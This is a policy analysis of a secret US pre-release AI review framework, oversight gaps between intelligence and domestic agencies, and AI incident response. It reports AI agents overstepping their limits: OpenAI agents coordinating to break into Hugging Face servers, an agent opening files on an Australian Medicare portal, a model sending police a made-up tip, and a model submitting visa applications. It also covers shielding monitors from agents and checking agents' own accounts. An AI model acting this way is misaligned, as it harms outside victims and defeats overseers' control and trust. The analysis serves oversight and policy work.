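The refusal included a list of the records the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by a small news site, reports that the listed records total 60 pages. The framework, dated 31 July, takes up seven of them. Another 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its public release. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

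The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the framework. One is an exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. The official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified, so this exemption is hard to justify unless officials have since classified some or all of it. Another exemption protects internal advice and drafts. Courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they already apply, although it also covers some communications with the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

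The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. It says that it drew them from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would also tell hackers which organisations had early access to a powerful model. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming anyone. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, accepts secrecy for test details that could help an attacker, but not for the definition of a covered model or the criteria officials apply. It adds that secrecy invites suspicion, since an approval can look like a favour and a refusal like a punishment. Many people had already raised that suspicion about the withdrawal of Fable 5.

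### What Britain publishes

UK AISI's reports show that a tester can publish results without revealing the test itself. Its Mythos report gave the number of steps in the simulated attack, how many attempts the model made and how many it finished, but not enough detail to rebuild the network and train a model on it. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it and published the troubling result after the release, so it informed the public without telling thieves what an unreleased model could do.

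The institute has also published its own mistakes, including the hacking evaluation in which its agents attacked real targets and the set-up error that gave models a head start on the Zero Energy network. Readers can take an error like that into account when interpreting the score, but if the NSA's secret benchmark contains a similar mistake, only a small cleared group can do so.

The British institute keeps much of its research private and chooses what to release, so outsiders can't tell whether the published results are typical. It also has an easier job than the NSA, because Britain has no threshold for when a model needs special handling. An unwelcome result embarrasses a developer but doesn't trigger a review. Developers might be less willing to accept publication if more depended on the score.

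### One official sets the standard and applies it

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under the order the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch errors. The order's wording on this is ambiguous, and the Director shares the work with other departments and must consult other officials. But they all work for the same president, and the order doesn't assign any of them to check the Director's decisions.

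A threshold that is too high is less likely to be noticed than one that is too low. If it is too low, developers whose harmless models face extra scrutiny have good reason to complain, although Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order gives them no formal way to challenge a designation. If it is too high, a dangerous model passes without special handling, and the developer is unlikely to object, while the people at risk don't know there is a problem. An outside check is therefore most valuable for finding models that the government should have caught.

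Hickok, who heads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists other missing safeguards. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can still ask for secret briefings, but their members can't repeat most of what they hear, and the committees that oversee commerce and science don't automatically get the same information. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

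Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for "executive discretion and secrecy", in AP's paraphrase. He said that "all of these decisions are of immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly. His objection would apply even if the NSA's tests were excellent, because the public still would not know how officials weighed the results against other interests.

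The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore fix problems the NSA found before releasing a model, which may matter more for safety than a public report. Agencies could also use this provision to let cleared academics check the benchmark. But officials decide what is appropriate, and there is no public sign that they have shared an assessment with independent researchers. Hickok adds that some of a developer's own staff might not learn the result if they lack security clearances.

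Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, offers another defence. It agrees that a secret process won't inspire confidence, but argues that critics expect too much of the tests, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It says the scheme's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including for its own hacking and defence, and that officials would want to keep this private anyway.

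The column's defence works if the tests are only an early warning for the government, because a spy agency doesn't owe the public a report on every capability it notices. But the government also uses the scheme to help choose which organisations get a powerful model first, and a bank left off the list can fairly ask to know the criteria. Officials have presented the framework as part of their answer to public worry about AI, but it can't reassure people who can't see any part of it.

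### Who could check the testers

Recent proposals would use federally funded research centres, auditors hired under September's White House Accord, or evaluators who work inside the AI companies. How well each works as a check depends on who pays for it, who grants the evaluator access and who can end the arrangement.

| Check | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres | The Defense Department, through its contracts | The developer supplies the model; the government supplies any secret tests | The department, or a developer that leaves the voluntary scheme |
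| Accord auditors | Probably the company | The company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Donors or the company, depending on the evaluator | The company | The company |

**Research centres.** Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term work for a government sponsor and are run by universities or non-profits. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

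Liu borrows the division of work from FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which an outside assessor tests a company's security and federal officials decide whether agencies may use the service. Under her plan, a research centre would assess the model and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

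Her version improves on FedRAMP, under which cloud companies normally pay their own assessors. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can argue that an assessor has misapplied one. Her version is weaker here because a developer couldn't do that with a classified threshold.

The centres are independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them, and the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that Liu names. An assessor whose main customer is the NSA may find it awkward to report that the NSA's benchmark is faulty. The department could reduce this problem by choosing a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are also federally funded research centres and don't depend on the NSA for their budgets. Any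 such assessor would add time to a process that gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it.

Research centres could catch technical mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily tell the public more, because the agencies could classify the centres' reports. Congress could fix that by requiring the assessor to publish a short annual statement of how many models it had tested and how often it had disagreed with the agencies' decisions.

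On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

The arrangement resembles a financial audit, in which a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. Investors can place some trust in these audits because accountants work to public standards and listed companies have to publish the auditor's opinion. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors. The Accord has no equivalent safeguards so far, and AI testing has no agreed standards for an auditor to apply.

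The auditors are also supposed to assess only whether systems work as their designers intended. If a developer trained a model to find software flaws and it did so very well, it would pass that test, although this is the kind of model that worries the NSA. Auditors could still usefully check a company's safety promises, such as whether it ran the tests it described. Government testers rarely check this.

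**Evaluators inside the companies.** In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could see much that a government test before release misses, including how staff use unreleased models and what goes wrong during training. UK AISI's researchers, by contrast, reportedly learn little about how the top models are trained.

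The best evidence of what invited outsiders can achieve is the investigation of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They used roughly 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, with about 700 joining the attack. Their analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and about six weeks after the attack. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy and points out that the investigators can't know whether the federal framework tests for the same kind of failure.

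OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company may be less cooperative when evaluators find a problem that nobody else knows about. AP noted that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. METR is a non-profit that relies on donations, but even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on that developer for access to evidence.

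An access agreement could discourage a company from withdrawing an evaluator's access. It could require the company to give several months' notice and let the evaluator announce that its access had ended. It could also let the evaluator publish its findings after a model's release, with a short delay for fixing flaws, so that the company couldn't keep unwelcome findings private by ending the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI could accept these terms without waiting for Congress or the White House, and CAISI could ask for similar terms in its agreements with them, if officials allowed it to publish.

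## What falls between foreign intelligence and domestic testing

Since 1947, Congress and successive presidents have separated foreign intelligence from the government's dealings with people and companies at home, giving the work to different agencies under different rules. Frontier models fit this arrangement badly. American companies build most of the leading ones in the United States, but foreign states may want to steal or misuse them, and an AI agent running in California can break into a computer anywhere. Each agency could miss such a danger by assuming that another is responsible.

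### Where the divide comes from

In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and denied it police powers, subpoena powers and any role in internal security, as some members feared an American secret police. These limits apply only to the CIA. President Truman created the NSA separately, by a secret memorandum in 1952, to intercept foreign communications.

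From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, many of them to or from Americans. A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed the arrangement, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The Act generally requires agencies to get a special court's approval to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. A 2008 amendment made it easier for the NSA to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies.

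Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the general rules for US intelligence agencies. They may collect information about a "US person" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers American citizens and most companies incorporated in the United States, including OpenAI. The order also leaves most intelligence collection inside the country to the FBI.

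The NSA's duty to protect government computers comes from other documents. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of "national security systems". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a summary of Order 14409, describes these as federal systems involved in intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command or weapons. Congress had already made NIST responsible for security standards for the government's other computers in the Computer Security Act of 1987, partly because members did not want the NSA in charge of unclassified systems. The present rivalry between the NSA and NIST's testing centre follows this division.

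### What a company's consent allows

None of these rules stops an intelligence agency from testing an American company's model if the company agrees. The 1978 Act deals with surveillance, and typing questions into a model supplied by its developer doesn't intercept anyone's messages. Reagan's order expressly lets agencies collect information about a US person with that person's consent. Agencies may also lend equipment and experts to other departments, so NSA staff can help with a CAISSI test, although the lender's general counsel must approve each loan of experts.

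The NSA has a duty to examine some models, whether or not they count as covered frontier models under Order 14409. In May 2026 the Defense Department agreed with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A model on such a network is part of a national security system, so the NSA has a reason to check its security.

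The NSA needs a mandate for anything else. Federal agencies may spend money only on purposes that Congress has approved, and an NSA team that spent months testing chatbots on chemistry would have to explain which of its missions this served. Order 14409 settles the question for hacking, but no public document does so for chemistry, biology or loss of control. NSA staff also learn to be careful with information about Americans, which probably discourages wider testing. The telegram affair is a good reason for that caution, but a president could still tell the NSA to test more widely.

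In the same affair, the telegraph companies agreed to hand over the messages, but their customers did not. A developer can likewise offer its own model to the government, but its consent does not cover users' conversations, which testers would need to learn how people really misuse the model. Federal law generally stops communications companies from voluntarily giving their customers' messages to the government, but how it applies to chatbots is less clear. Anthropic avoided the problem in its nuclear project by using artificial conversations. A developer's consent would no longer be needed if Congress made NSA reviews compulsory, as Gottheimer and Lawler propose. The courts might then have to decide whether forcing a developer to hand over a model is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

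### Rival models and weapons knowledge

If the law permits most of this testing, the gaps must come from a lack of instructions, skills or people doing the work. The table shows the publicly known position in early December 2026, though secret instructions could have changed some of it.

| Possible gap | Who has the mandate | Who has the capacity | Who acts publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing American and foreign models | CAISSI, for models it can obtain; intelligence agencies, for foreign secrets | CAISSI, UK AISI and intelligence agencies, each for part of it | CAISSI and UK AISI, on downloadable models |
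| Chemical and biological dangers | CAISSI, for unclassified tests; nobody named for classified ones | National laboratories, Homeland Security and others | CAISSI, UK AISI and developers |
| Loss of control | No US body told to test for it | UK AISI, CAISSI, non-profits and developers | UK AISI and developers |
| Models used inside a company before release | Nobody | Mainly the developer | Developers, with some invited outsiders |
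| AI incidents that cross borders | Nobody with authority at both ends | The developer and the two countries' cyber agencies | The developer, once it notices |

The gap in comparing American and Chinese models is the easiest of these to close. CAISI already tests both on the same tasks when it can get them, as it did with DeepSeek. If a foreign army keeps a model to itself, intelligence officers might find out how much computing power went into it or how its users rate it, but they could rarely run it. Any comparison would then be between a measured score for the American model and an estimate for the foreign one.

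Intelligence analysts also tend to study foreign forces and leave American ones to the military. The Pentagon long had a small Office of Net Assessment to compare the two, but in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon's AI office create a team to monitor China's progress in advanced AI. To compare that progress with America's, the team would also need to see CAISSI's and the NSA's results for unreleased American models. Cleared officials could arrange this without a new law.

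The gap in chemistry and biology matters more because the possible harm is greater. Trump limited Order 14409 to hacking and then cancelled Biden's instructions on weapons tests, so the only testing on the public record is CAISI's unclassified work. The useful knowledge is split between foreign intelligence and domestic bodies. Intelligence agencies know which steps old foreign weapons programmes failed at, the FBI investigates people in the United States who try to make poisons, and laboratory scientists can judge whether a procedure would work.

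Suppose a model correctly solves a problem that held up a foreign programme for years. A reviewer with a doctorate might mark the answer as routine textbook chemistry, while an analyst who had read the secret files would see it as a serious warning. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce could have the two work together, but no public document requires anyone to make sure this happens for each new model.

### Agents that act on their own

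Intelligence officers look for adversaries, and there is none to find when an AI agent exceeds its limits with no foreign government or criminal behind it. Prosecutors have a similar difficulty when the agent's operators did not intend the access, because the main US law against hacking punishes people who access a computer intentionally.

The NSA still has relevant skills. Its staff know how to find an intruder who hides on a network and tries to keep access, and some of the same methods should work when the intruder is an AI model. They are less likely to know why a model behaved as it did or whether more training would stop the behavior. UK AISI has published the most work on those questions, including its simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

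In the United States, officials have mostly left this to the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord on 3 December. The companies agreed that by the end of the year they would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, and announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They also committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, but it sets no legal penalty for missing them.

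A test before release can also come too late. Developers use new models on their own work before anyone outside sees them, and agents can cause trouble during training. Order 14409 links the government's early access with a model's release to trusted partners, so the government may never see a model that stays inside the company.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached someone outside the company. The co-founder's own tally is above 80 incidents, but this is an estimate by someone whose business is security. Even the lower figure suggests that much of the danger arises before a model reaches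 the stage at which governments usually test it.

Officials could extend the early-access scheme to models in internal use. This would cover the period when these incidents happened, but it would require many more tests, often of half-finished models that change every week. Developers would also have to show the government their most valuable secrets much earlier. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might achieve more with fewer drawbacks, because they wouldn't have to take a copy of each new version away to test.

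### The Australian portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. According to TechRadar, the site was the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which pays health and welfare benefits, and Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened.

The breach happened by the end of June and OpenAI found it no earlier than August, so the company took at least a month to notice. It then took at most about seven weeks to tell Australia. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the second delay, but Australia would still have heard at least a month after the breach.

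Each agency could have had a reason to think the incident was someone else's responsibility. The NSA follows foreign hackers, but the intruder came from an American company, which Reagan's order protects as a US person. CISA helps defend American civilian networks, but the portal was Australian. The FBI investigates computer crime, but there may have been no crime if nobody intended the access. CAISSI tests models that companies choose to show it and has no duty to monitor what those models do the rest of the time. Australian officials were responsible for the portal but had no right to inspect OpenAI's records.

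Australia and the United States share intelligence more closely than almost any other two countries, and the NSA works every day with its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate. The NSA could have warned the directorate within hours, but it had no warning from OpenAI to pass on until OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

Other incidents suggest that slow detection is common. TechRadar reports that a made-up tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A few bad cases can't show how quickly companies usually notice, since incidents caught at once attract less attention. But they suggest that better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped Services Australia more than a pre-release test by any agency.

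The victim may also have had evidence. Laws on reporting cyberattacks mostly place the duty on the organisation that was attacked, which is sensible when the attacker is a criminal who won't report it. When the attacker is an AI agent, its developer may be willing to report what happened and have the better records. But TechRadar's article advises organisations to keep logs that agents can't alter and to check an agent's own account of events. A government portal that did this could find an intrusion without waiting for the developer to report it.

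### What three agencies agreed in October

Intelligence and domestic agencies can cooperate when they choose to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on AI agents, sets out ten practices in five stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies also ask companies to track near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. These would be useful to testers because they reveal weaknesses before anyone outside the company is harmed.

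The advice draws on each agency's expertise. CISA and the NSA have long told organisations to limit access, monitor their networks and rebuild compromised machines from clean copies. The newer advice concerns the model. According to the National Law Review, companies should protect their monitoring systems from the agents being monitored, and use people, or models from a different family, to check the key facts of an incident. If the incident happened during training, they should recover in a way that doesn't reward the model's bad behaviour or make it harder to spot next time.

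The agencies ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and, after meeting their legal duties, to share details of incidents and near-misses with both CAISSI and the NSA's centre. A developer that followed this advice would have notified Services Australia, which would count as an affected party. But the advice is voluntary, and a company can't notify anyone until it has detected the problem.

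The TechRadar article criticises the agencies for writing mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, which leaves out most of the victims, and for using a definition that excludes cases where an attacker tricked an agent. The exclusion is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a model misbehaves by itself, but it is less helpful to whoever runs the portal, whose files are just as exposed either way. The first criticism is weightier, because existing guidance on cyberattacks already covers hacked agents to some extent.

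MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants and plans to revise its main guide to handling cyber incidents. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST also signed an agreement in August with the Energy Department's Office of Science on AI work under the Genesis Mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These are signs of cooperation, but it is easier for agencies to write advice together than to share a secret test result or agree on whether to delay a model.

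### The case for the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's task force on AI, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, could in principle close all five gaps, because its leaders come from both intelligence and domestic agencies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

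The group adopted its charter on 15 October at its first official meeting, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. By then the group has to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The reported charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

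The White House has divided the work among the leaders. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael has reporting and response, Kupor has critical infrastructure, and Ferguson has law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross lead a working group on carrying out the White House Accord. The group has also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers, which David Sacks will lead, on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

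Those subjects include two of the gaps, biology and loss of control. Michael's committee is to design a way for companies to warn the government early, which was missing in the Australian case, at least on the American side. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders have already warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Clayton can also call on the intelligence agencies for information about foreign models, and Michael's department includes the NSA.

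The Force can ask every agency for help, but the work may still go undone. It doesn't test models, and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce or Energy Department, whose staff do much of the testing for risks other than hacking. Its first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force's report could recommend that the president assign classified biological tests to a named agency, which would be more useful than another committee. House Democrat Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

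### An intelligence chief and domestic industry

The main worry about Clayton's role is that an official whose agencies collect secrets will oversee American companies that hold millions of people's private conversations. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relays a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. A company's report of a rogue agent could contain users' data, and its report of a new jailbreak could help a hacking unit. If both go into a Pentagon-designed system, the companies and their customers have good reason to ask who can read the reports and for what purpose.

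Clayton's background is some reassurance, since he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with the industry. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, so the intelligence agencies wouldn't be acting as police. The White House also says the Force will consult civil liberties groups. But Clayton's successor may have spent a career in espionage, and a charter gives the public less protection than a law.

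Clayton also wants American AI to win, arguing that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would itself create dangers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He may be right, but an official who believes this has a reason to see testing delays as dangerous. The same worry would apply to a Commerce Secretary leading the group. The objection specific to an intelligence chief is about secrecy and data, and Congress or the president could meet much of it with written rules. The rules could let CAISSI or another civilian office receive companies' reports and remove unneeded user data, and could forbid agencies to use a reported flaw for hacking until its maker has had time to fix it.

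### The 9/11 comparison

Clayton's office exists because of an earlier failure at the same boundary. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two members of al-Qaeda, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. It learned that Mihdhar had an American visa and, by March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not get them put on a watch list until August 2001. The FBI then began to search for Mihdhar, but one of its analysts misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases and told a criminal investigator that he couldn't take part. Less than two weeks later, both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

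The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that foreign intelligence agencies had watched for attacks overseas while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells at home. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would come to attack targets inside the country. The Commission proposed a national centre where staff from all the agencies would pool what they knew. President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center that August, and in December Congress wrote it into law and created the post of Director of National Intelligence.

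The FBI analyst applied a stricter rule than the law required, and officials who assume that an intelligence agency can't examine an American company's model would be making the same kind of mistake. Later events also showed that a coordinating centre can pool information without making anyone responsible for acting on it. In November 2009 a Nigerian man's father warned American officials about him, and several agencies held other clues, but the next month the man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to go off properly. President Obama responded in part by ordering that specific responsibility be assigned for following up each lead.

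The comparison misleads in other ways. Before September 2001, different government offices already held important pieces of the answer, so sharing files could have helped. In the Australian case, the information was on a company's computers, and sharing between the CIA, the FBI and CAISSI would not have produced it. The hijackers were also hiding, whereas developers are known companies that sometimes invite investigators in. Finding out what a new model can do takes experiments as well as files, so the government needs testers with enough time and money to run them.

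The Australian breach also ran in the opposite direction, from an American company to a foreign government's computers. American voters and Congress have less reason to press for action when the victims are abroad, so this kind of gap may stay open longer. The 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and led Congress to act within months of the Commission's report, while the known AI incidents of 2026 have mostly been break-ins and embarrassments.

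The counterterrorism centre has a permanent staff and a Senate-confirmed director, while the Force lasts only 120 days unless Trump extends it. If it expires, another body will have to run the reporting system Michael is designing. CAISI and the NSA's centre have each already asked companies for much the same reports.
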